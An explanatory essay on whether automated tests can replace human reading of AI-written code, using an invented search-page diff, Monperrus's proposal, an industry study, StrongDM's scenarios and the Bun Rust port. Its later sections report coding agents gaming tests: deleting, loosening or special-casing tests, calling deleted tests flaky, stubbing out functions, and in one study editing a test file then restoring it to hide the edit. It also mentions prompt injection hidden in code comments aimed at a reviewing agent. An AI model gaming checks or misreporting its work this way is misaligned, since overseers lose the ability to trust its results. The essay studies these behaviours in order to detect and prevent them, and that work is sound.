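# Whether automated tests can replace human reading of AI-written code changes

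## What tests and readers each check in a code change

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Automated tests check the same change by running it. Software teams have long relied on both, but coding agents have made the reading harder to keep up with. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model that works in a loop, reading and writing files, running commands and tests, and trying again until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, January 2026) reports that over 30% of senior developers say they ship mostly AI-generated code. Some programmers who work alone now leave most of their AI-generated code unread and count on tests to catch the mistakes. Anyone deciding whether to accept an AI-written change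 unread needs to know what tests and readers each check.

### From diff to merge

Programmers keep a program's code in a repository, which stores the current version and every past one. They do new work on a branch, a parallel copy, so that unfinished changes don't affect the main version. A diff lists the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for checks and review. Merging the pull request means accepting the change into the shared code base. According to *About pull requests* by GitHub, whose site hosts many such repositories, a reviewer sees a description, the results of the automated checks, the diff under the heading "Files changed", and a box that shows what still prevents merging.

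GitHub lets administrators protect a branch by blocking any merge that lacks the checks or reviews they choose to require. They can also allow auto-merge, which merges a pull request as soon as it meets every requirement, according to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*. If a team uses auto-merge and requires checks but no review, its changes can merge without anyone reading them.

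The checks usually run under continuous integration. Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, uses the term for a practice in which every team member merges into the shared code at least once a day and an automated build that includes tests verifies each merge. GitHub uses it more narrowly, for the automated builds and tests that run after each commit (a saved set of changes).

### What the automated checks look at

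A test suite is a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. If any test fails, the build fails. Fowler judges a suite by imagining an imp who can make small changes to the product code, such as commenting out a line or reversing a condition, but cannot change the tests. If the suite is sound, any damage the imp does will make a test fail. This is an ideal, and Fowler acknowledges that real tests do not find everything.

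A test has to run the code and then check whether the result is right. The check is the harder part, and whatever performs it is called the test oracle. It is usually an assertion, a line in the test that fails unless a stated condition holds, or else a stored expected output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the idea formally. An oracle D takes a sequence a of stimuli applied to the program and responses observed from it, and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. The paper compares D with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An unsound oracle lets bugs through, an incomplete one raises false alarms, and in general no oracle can be both sound and complete.

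A test oracle, which determines whether a program behaved correctly, can come from a formal specification or an earlier version of the program. Detecting a crash requires hardly any oracle. When none of these is adequate, as Barr and colleagues point out, the last resort is a person who knows the informal, unwritten expectations for the program.

Static analysis tools examine source code for likely faults without running it. O'Reilly's *Static Analysis*, a book chapter on practice at Google, gives as examples a constant expression that overflows and a test that never runs. According to IEEE's *Static Analysis*, the method is attractive because it analyzes all possible executions, while a test observes only one. The most familiar example is a type checker, which confirms that each operation receives a kind of value it can handle, such as a number where it needs one.

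Formal verification goes further than tests or human reading by providing a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the code must do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, but it does not establish anything the specification leaves out.

### What code review is for

Michael Fagan formalised code inspection in 1976 as a group exercise in which colleagues went through the code line by line in long meetings. Review today is lighter. A reviewer opens the diff in a tool, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for another version.

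The standard account of what people want from code review comes from a Microsoft study, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed code, sorted 570 review comments into categories, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. When the programmers ranked their three main reasons for reviewing, 44% put finding defects first and 39% put code improvement first. Code improvement covers readability, consistency and dead code, and by definition excludes correctness. Reviewers who care about it also check that a change follows the team's conventions. Smaller shares put first finding a better solution (17%), team awareness (9%), knowledge transfer (8%) and shared ownership of the code (6%). The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have marked more than one first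 reason.

The percentages can make the less popular reasons for review look less important than they are. All but one of the interviewees brought up learning without being asked. One developer added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer only so that everybody would hear of his change before it went in. Managers spoke of transparency, meaning that nobody should be able to "secretly" change what the program does.

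Monperrus reduces the list to four goals: find defects, enforce style and conventions, pass knowledge between team members, and keep the team aware of how its code is changing. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, names readability and maintainability as the main goal at Google, whereas the Microsoft programmers put finding defects first. Google also requires another engineer to confirm that a change is appropriate and does what its author claims.

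Tests directly address only the first of the four goals, finding defects. Style checkers and formatters already handle a good deal of the second, improving the code. People gain knowledge and awareness by reading the change, so a team that stops reading has to get them some other way or go without. Bacchelli and Bird found that readers catch fewer defects than the survey answers would suggest.

### A constructed example: the search page

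In this invented example, a site's search page shows twenty results at a time, or fifty or a hundred if the visitor prefers. Someone notices that every full page is missing its last result and asks an agent to fix it. The agent opens a pull request with the description "Fix missing last result on search page". In the diff below, a minus marks a removed line, a plus marks an added line, and unmarked lines give context.

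```diff
  search.py

- SEARCH_TIMEOUT = 5
+ SEARCH_TIMEOUT = 30

  def results_page(request, page, size):
      query = request.args["q"]
      hits = search(query, timeout=SEARCH_TIMEOUT)
+     if "preview" in request.args:
+         hits = search(query, timeout=SEARCH_TIMEOUT, private=True)
      start = page * size
-     end = start + size - 1
+     end = start + 20
      rows = hits[start:end]
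      last = min(end + 1, len(hits))
      caption = f"{start + 1}–{last} of {len(hits)}"
      return rows, caption

  test_search.py

  def test_first_page():
      rows, caption = results_page(request_for("tea"), page=0, size=20)
-     assert caption == "1–20 of 41"
+     assert len(rows) == 20
+     assert "of 41" in caption
```

The old code stopped one result short, so a page meant to show twenty results showed only 1 to 19. The old test missed the bug because it checked only the caption, which was correct. With the new code, the first page shows twenty results and the test passes. Visitors who keep the default page size would no longer see the bug.

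There are four faults in the diff all the same:

- **The repair works only for the tested page size.** It has the number 20 where it needs `size`. A visitor who asks for fifty results per page gets results 1 to 20 on the first page and 51 to 70 on the second. The old code lost one result in fifty; the new code loses thirty.
- **The timeout has changed.** The page used to wait five seconds for the search server before giving up and now waits thirty. Nobody asked for this.
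- **The caption assertion is looser.** The repair moved `end` but left the `end + 1` further down alone, so the caption now reads "1–21 of 41" above twenty results. The old assertion would have failed. The new one looks only for "of 41".
- **There is a condition that the description does not mention.** Anyone who adds a `preview` parameter to the page's address gets private documents in the results. It may be a debugging aid that the agent forgot to take out, or it may be a deliberate back door. The two lines would look the same either way.

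| Fault | Automated checks that could show it | What a reader would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed page size | A test with any other page size; a proof that every result appears on some page | The 20 in place of `size` |
| Timeout | A test with a slow search server that measures the wait | A changed line unrelated to the request |
| Loosened assertion | The old test, run on the new code; a rule that flags edits to existing tests | An exact comparison turned into a partial one |
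| Unmentioned condition | A test that sets `preview`; a security scan with a rule about private documents | Two lines that the description does not account for |

A type checker would pass the whole diff because every value in it has the right type. The other automated checks in the table could all be written, but someone has to think of them first, and they are missing for different reasons.

The page-size fault is an ordinary overlooked case. In *Testing Code*, Ames, Ivančić and colleagues call such cases inevitable, however careful the engineers are. One of their remedies is fuzzing, which sends random requests to a system. Random page sizes would trigger this fault quickly, but because the faulty page does not crash, fuzzing would expose it only if the oracle also checked that each page showed the right number of results.

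Barr and colleagues count execution time, like a program's output, among the things a test can observe. The search page's test checks two outputs but doesn't measure time, so it can't distinguish a timeout of thirty seconds from one of five.

Fowler's imp could not have loosened the assertion because it has no access to the tests, but a coding agent normally does. In Barr and colleagues' terms, the agent has made the oracle unsound with respect to the caption, because the oracle now accepts a wrong caption. GitHub's *Review AI-generated code* warns reviewers about a cruder form of this problem, in which an AI tool deletes or skips tests instead of fixing them.

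A test would find the hidden condition only by setting `preview`, and a person who did not know about the parameter would have no reason to write that test. A reader is better placed to find it because the diff does not match its description. Human authors cause such mismatches too. One developer complained to Bacchelli and Bird that people describe one thing and do many more.

### Two views, and a question about size

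Monperrus argues that human review is no longer a necessary part of quality control and that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost. On this view, an independent agent's sign-off is enough for most changes when supported by test coverage thresholds, security scans and style reports. Human approval is still required for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. Some of the solo developers in Osmani's account go further in practice and treat the test suite as the main safeguard. If automated checks are good enough, the length of a diff also stops mattering, since the checks run on ten thousand lines just as they do on ten.

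Osmani takes the opposing view that a pull request should arrive with evidence that it works, including tests, and that a person should then review it for risk, intent and accountability. GitHub similarly recommends running the tests and static analysis first, then asking whether the code solves the right problem. Supporters of this view worry that a passing test suite does not check for behaviour outside the request, tests that the change itself has weakened, or purposes that the description leaves out.

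Osmani advises teams to break an agent's work into small pieces because these are "easier for AI to produce and for humans to review". This combines a claim about correctness, that an agent is less likely to get a small edit wrong, with a claim about oversight, that a reader is more likely to notice when the edit is wrong. Either could be true without the other. On the search page, the minimal edit (the smallest change that meets the request) alters two lines of product code, setting `end` to `start + size` and dropping the `+ 1` from the caption's calculation. A diff that changed only `end`, to `start + 20`, would still be wrong, even though it would be half as long and quicker to read.

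## The case for merging without reading, and how it is done

Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, believes he is the first to argue that coding agents should completely replace mandatory human review. His proposal relies on tests and on an independent agent that reviews the code in place of a person. He published the argument in June 2026, basing it on other researchers' results rather than a new experiment.

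### The argument against human review

Monperrus claims that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. He thinks human reviewers are poor at finding defects, and cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded in 2015 that code reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. A person reads a diff, whereas an agent can read the whole file, the test suite, the history of every function involved and the documentation, then write a fix and rerun the tests. Agents can also enforce conventions that are too loose for a formatter, such as consistent naming. He would also have them pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation at each merge, which he expects to work better than a busy colleague's comments.

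The claim is weakest on team awareness. A team will not learn much about how its code is changing from an explanation that nobody has to read. Monperrus names team awareness as one of the four goals, but he discusses security in its place when he argues goal by goal. He concedes that colleagues would talk less about their code, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

Much of Monperrus's evidence for what agents can do comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of them in early trials, and by late 2025 the best agents resolved more than 70%. An agent resolves an issue when its patch passes the project's tests, so these scores can't be used to judge whether passing the tests is enough. They also measure writing code rather than reviewing it. For reviewing, he cites CodeReviewer, a 2022 model whose comments were at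 least comparable to those of trained people on "a significant fraction" of its evaluation set, but not on all of it.

Monperrus then criticises the arrangement that most organisations adopted first, in which an agent writes the code and a person has to approve it. He argues that an agent can produce hundreds of lines that look sensible but contain an error that only running the code, or tracing its data step by step, would expose. Reviewers don't have time to check for such errors, so they see tidy code and passing tests and approve the change without checking it properly. The queue of changes awaiting review also grows as fast as the agents write. Monperrus supports the claim about careless approval with the 2015 Microsoft paper, which is about code that people wrote, so he was largely guessing about agents' code. Evidence published a month later suggests that he was right about the volume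 of review but only partly right about its quality.

Finally, he argues that the drawbacks of human review already outweigh its benefits. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, authors often wait more than a day for useful comments, and harsh comments drive some newcomers out of open-source projects. He accepts that people catch defects an agent would miss, but argues that there are fewer of these as agents improve. However, he gives numbers only for the drawbacks. Without an estimate of how many defects people still catch, or how much damage those defects would do, nobody can tell whether he is right, and the answer surely differs between a payment system and an internal dashboard.

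### Blind spots and accountability

Monperrus accepts that if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the vulnerabilities that the writer tends to produce. He proposes that models specialising in security sign off on security. To reduce ordinary missed defects, he suggests requiring several independent agents, possibly running on different models, to all agree before a change is merged. He also wants reviewing agents to report any uncertainty.

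A second reviewer helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two agents that each miss one fault in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they always miss the same faults. Monperrus has no data on where real agents fall between these extremes. He also concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment or a variable name.

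Another objection is that law and company policy assume a named person made the decision to merge, so an automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when the change does harm. Monperrus replies that pull requests were never the right place for ethical scrutiny, which belongs in setting requirements and monitoring after release. He argues that organisations can govern a reviewing agent like any other automated check, and send a change to a person when the agent is uncertain or flags a high risk. His reply covers who should consider users' privacy and when, but not who is accountable for a change that an agent wrongly approved. His exceptions for high-risk and regulated code partly fill this gap, but a team would still need its own rules for choosing what to merge unread.

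### What happened to review at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

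| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though some of that rise would have happened without AI. He et al. compared each developer with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

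The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is close to what Monperrus predicted, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and one result goes against him. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than the others, so reviewers still cared about agents' code but had too much of it to review.

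*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations that do AI work, human reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests made with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests made with AI, and to 46% on the rest. In open source, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI tool close without any explicit review.

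### What flat revert rates show

He and colleagues did not find more changes being undone at the company they studied, as would be expected if less reading let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell a little, and the merge rate drifted down slightly, from 91% to 85%. Authors also did not follow their AI-authored pull requests with bug fixes more often than with new features in the next week or two.

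That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It is weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Reverts fell by about a fifth as a share of pull requests because pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, while reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times (1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78).

A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault, tracing it to a particular change and choosing to undo that change rather than patch it. On the constructed search page, visitors would probably notice the missing results, and the team would probably patch the problem. Nobody would revert the `preview` condition until somebody found it. Bug-fix pull requests at the company grew 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones. People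 still reviewed 68% of the changes, so the figures come from a company that reads less and don't show what would happen at one that reads nothing.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells access-management software, has a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, describes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* how he and two colleagues set up the team in July 2025.

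The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and the agents then began to take shortcuts. For example, a function that consists of `return true` will pass a narrowly written test but do nothing useful. McCarthy saw that when a test is stored in the code base, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code or write code that passes the test trivially. Adding more tests of the same kind would not prevent either. He also found pass-or-fail tests too rigid for products that contain language models, because their behavior varies from run to run and judging the result often takes another model.

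The team's answer was to replace tests with what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do, from beginning to end, and the team often keeps it outside the code base, much as machine-learning researchers hold back data to evaluate a model. Agents start from a specification and the scenarios, write the code, and run it. A language model then examines each trajectory, the course of one run through a scenario, and judges whether the user would probably be satisfied. The team calls the resulting score satisfaction:

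satisfaction = trajectories that probably satisfy the user ÷ all trajectories observed

The agents revise the code and run it again until the results converge.

Because the products connect to other companies' services, the team also had agents build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. These copies reproduce each service's programming interface and its edge cases. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them without fees or usage limits, and can stage failures that would be dangerous on the real service. If a copy is wrong, though, code can pass the scenario and still fail in use.

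Keeping scenarios away from the code addresses a weakness, since agents' code often does worse on held-out tests than on visible ones. Scenarios could expose the search page's fixed page size and longer timeout, but like ordinary tests, they would miss the `preview` condition unless somebody thought to write one that used it. Satisfaction is also an average, which suits some faults better than others. If one run in a hundred goes wrong, satisfaction is 99%, which may be acceptable when the fault is a clumsy chatbot answer but not when it is a leaked document.

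McCarthy explains the method in his post but does not show how well it works. He gives no figures for the faults that reached users, and he does not say what score a product needs before the team considers it finished.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The port of Bun from Zig to Rust has a much fuller public record. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory themselves, and his team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by memory freed twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude agents to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026.

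Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a model Anthropic had not yet released. He has every reason to want the port to look good. He went about it as follows:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Agents wrote a second guide to how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Reviewing agents checked both guides, and Sumner read them himself.
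2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file one agent translated, two reviewed and one applied the corrections.
3. As many as 64 agents at a time then translated the rest. None of the code worked yet.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents fixed them package by package. Some agents made errors disappear by replacing the offending functions with empty ones. Sumner changed their instructions and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.
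5. The agents worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.
6. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the port on 14 May. He did not yet release it as a stable version.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing of every parser in Bun. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times. This led to around 15 pull requests with fixes, which people review.

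The diff added more than a million lines. To review it, Sumner relied first on the test suite, which is written in TypeScript and could therefore run against both the Zig program and the Rust one. On Linux, the tests make about 1.39 million checks. Cloudflare similarly relied on existing tests for vinext, its AI-written reimplementation of the Next.js web framework. Sumner also relied on reviewing agents, which saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled but handed a block of memory to a library for later use and then freed it immediately. When a kind of mistake kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

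Later in the same post, he says that he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and that he read "a lot of the code" himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. Nobody could have read all of it in 11 days, but the person who knew the original best did read part of it, so the port is poor evidence for what happens when nobody reads the code.

### The faults that got through

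By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, a low rate. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside its brackets in every build, whereas Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. In one place, the omitted code was necessary for hot reloading, which updates a page while its developer edits the code, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in release builds.

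Another regression counts more against the method. An agent had put 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, next to a comment marking the number as a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. Two agents had reviewed every line, and no test stored that many filenames. A person who read that comment would very likely have asked about it.

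The compiler's protection is incomplete too. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as `unsafe`, which switches off some of the language's memory guarantees. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were inside such blocks. Most of the blocks are a single line that deals with C or C++ code. Sumner expects the number to fall but not to reach zero.

Critics also pointed out that some tests had changed in ways that let the Rust version pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade-press report from May 2026. Sumner reports that the port skipped or deleted no tests. Both can be true, because an agent can loosen a test without skipping or deleting it. Changing a test can also be legitimate. One of Bun's tests expected an error when the program read data nested 25,000 levels deep, and the Rust version failed it because it used less memory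 and read the data successfully. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the test or the program, and a suite that passes afterwards does not show whether they decided well.

Users have had mixed experiences since. Prisma, which makes database tools, ran a script that had exposed a memory leak in the Zig version and found the leak gone. Anthropic has shipped the port inside Claude Code, its coding agent, since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy, which supports the claim that Claude Code includes the port. The stable release slipped from a promised 7 July to 20 August. Shortly before it came out, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained of repeated broken promises and counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. In the previous month, one bot had made 15,800 commits to the project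 and Sumner had made 790.

Faults have kept appearing. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 list two regressions that arrived with 1.4.1: a memory leak, and a bug that gave two variables the same name when Bun packaged a program. The naming bug usually stopped the program from loading but could also leave it running with wrong results. Version 1.4.3, announced on 10 October in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed 166 issues. Later that month, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) mentioned fixes for several security advisories. The two it names concern a decompression component and a compromised security certificate, and neither looks like a translation error. Nobody has published a count of how many of these problems came from the port. The figure of 19 dates from before the stable release and is best read as a minimum.

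### Conditions the two cases share

StrongDM and Bun both had a standard of correct behaviour that did not come from the new code. At Bun, Sumner had a working program and the tests its developers had built up over years. At StrongDM, McCarthy's team had scenarios and real services to copy. Most pull requests have no standard as reliable. A new feature has no earlier version to match, and a bug fix is meant to change how the earlier version behaves, so someone has to define the right behaviour before it can be checked.

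Both also used agents to judge other agents' work, and both took up skilled people's time. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and adjusting their instructions, while StrongDM's engineers built a whole testing environment. Both methods are expensive. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and McCarthy tells teams that they have room for improvement if they spend less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage. Those sums can make sense for a million-line port or a product that agents will rewrite many times. For the team behind the search page, which has one test and a diff of about twenty lines, reading the diff is cheaper.

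## Checking that the tests were not weakened

A team that reads only part of a diff should start with the tests. A pass means the code and the tests agree, and an agent that can edit both can make them agree by changing either one. On the search page, the agent did this by loosening the test's caption assertion. Until someone confirms that the agent's changes did not weaken the tests, a pass is no evidence that the code is right.

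### How a pass loses its meaning

A test is weakened when somebody deletes, skips or loosens it so that code the original test would have failed can pass. An agent can also leave the tests alone and fit the code to them, or add tests that could hardly fail. These are all forms of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what it stands for. The table shows how each form might look on the search page.

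| What the agent does | On the search page | Where a reader could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or skips a test | Removes `test_first_page` | Test diff |
| Loosens an assertion | Looks only for "of 41" in the caption | Test diff |
| Rewrites an expected output | Changes the expected caption to "1–21 of 41" | Test diff |
| Special-cases the test's input | Gets the caption right only for the query "tea" | Code diff |
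| Writes a test that restates the code | Copies whatever the new code returns into a new test | Test diff, where it looks like extra testing |

Deleting tests is the crudest way to weaken them, but it can be made to look legitimate. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an example in which an agent deletes two failing tests, describes the commit as removing flaky ones, and reports that all tests now pass. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, and programmers remove such tests as routine maintenance.

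A loosened assertion may still look strict. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, gives the example of an assertion that every threshold is at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number. With "and" in place of "or", the assertion would have checked that every threshold was between 0 and 1.

Tests that restate the code are harder to spot because they add lines instead of removing them. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the researchers replaced the body of a mail-handling function with an instruction to return 0. The tests GPT-5.4 had written for that function still passed. They used a case in which the program had already seen every message, so a working function would also do nothing and return 0. The reference tests used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, and they failed on the broken version.

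Special-casing does not change the test files. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists signs of it in a code diff: constants that match the tests' expected values, branches for the exact inputs the tests use, and code that checks whether it is running under test. An agent can also interfere with how the tests are run, for example by changing the settings that select which tests run.

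### Rates on tasks built to tempt

It is hard to measure how often agents cheat to pass tests, because an edited test or an odd branch in the code may have an honest explanation. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. One version changed a single expected value, and the other added an assertion that conflicts with an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Since an agent could pass only by cheating, the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

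OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with conflicting assertions. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one altered value. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting assertions, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests despite the ban. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they special-cased inputs, wrote code that returned a different answer on a second call, and changed how the program compares values as well. A person who read only the test diff would have missed every method except the test edits.

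Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench half of the benchmark in November 2026 and kept a signed log of every action where the agents could not reach it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes came from special-casing on tasks with one altered value, where Sonnet's pass rate was 43%. No cheating run ended with an edited test file, but the log showed that in a few runs Sonnet changed the test file, ran it, and then restored the original, so the final diff did not show the edit.

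The gap between Sonnet's 43% and GPT-5's 2.9% on the same kind of task does not show that newer models cheat more, because Ghosh gave the agents tools for reading files and running commands, while GPT-5 had none in that test. Zhong and colleagues found that tools raised the cheating rate of most models. Instructions matter even more. On LiveCodeBench puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced their loosest prompt with their strictest. *Truthgate* is also the work of one person, who made the logging software it used, and it covers only single-function puzzles and one company's models.

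Anthropic runs similar tests before it releases a model. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment testing now covers more impossible tasks, "though it still has limits".

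Most programming tasks have an honest solution, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) examined what agents do when that solution is hard to find. The agents were given 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems in folders where they could read and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

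Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast is large and fits with *ImpossibleBench*. These agents rarely cheated because a task was hard, and cheated much more when the tests and the task disagreed. Claude Code, then running Sonnet 4, also gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. A heuristic solution might work through small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. They do not count this as reward hacking, but it would still be a problem for a team that merged the code.

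### Rates in ordinary work

In real projects, agents seem to remove tests less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository and for changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent had taken part, and the odds that it modified existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high. These figures count edits made for any reason and exclude pull requests that reviewers rejected, some perhaps because of a weakened test.

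*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment that screened 504 steps of work by four coding agents for tampering. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, which was appropriate because the task asked for new tests. They never marked a test to be skipped, and their versions of the tests never passed in a step where the repository's original tests failed.

Models behave worse during training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated review of a model being trained on tasks based on real pull requests, with passing tests as the reward. The review flagged tampering with test oracles in 3.69% of runs, tampering with the machinery that runs the tests in 8.25%, and code fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30%. Some of these suspicious patterns may be innocent. Flagged runs also passed less often, at 41 to 52%, compared with 60% for all runs.

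Training data contains special-casing as well. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked 873 agent-written fixes that had passed their tests and were then used to train another agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. The 6.9% also includes ordinary mistakes, so the share that special-cased the tests must be lower. No person checked the model's judgements.

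None of this evidence measures the tampering rate for finished products at work, but it suggests that the rate is low. Even a low rate can matter when agents produce many changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each active developer came to merge or propose about 44 pull requests a month. If one in a hundred of these weakened a test, a team of twenty would have about nine to find every month.

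### Keeping the deciding tests out of reach

A team can protect its tests with five steps, most of which it can automate.

1. **Run the deciding tests from a protected copy.** Save the tests, and the settings that select and run them, as they stood before the change, and keep the copy where the agent cannot write. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests altogether, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the honest tasks. Read-only tests restored the honest performance and blocked edits, though they did not prevent special-casing. A team can therefore show the agent most of the tests and hold some back, much as StrongDM keeps its scenarios outside the code base.
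2. **Tell the agent what to do about a test that looks wrong.** With the option to stop and call for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting assertions fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Ghosh cut Sonnet 5.5's cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to 6 by adding a sentence that a person would review the work, and to 1 by telling it not to special-case tests. The sentence has to come before the work starts, because 16 of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's main analysis were already in the agent's first draft.
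3. **List every edit to the test files.** The list should separate deleted tests, new skip markers, changed assertions and changed expected outputs from tests that are merely new. A count of the tests that ran before and after the change is a useful addition. A plain alarm for any edit would be useless, since it would have gone off in 445 of the 504 steps above.
4. **Have a person read the test diff, even if nobody reads the rest.** Removed and altered lines come first. For each one, the reader asks what wrong behaviour the old line would have caught that the new line lets through.
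5. **Check the code for special-casing.** Run the held-out tests, and give a separate model the code diff and the log of the agent's work.

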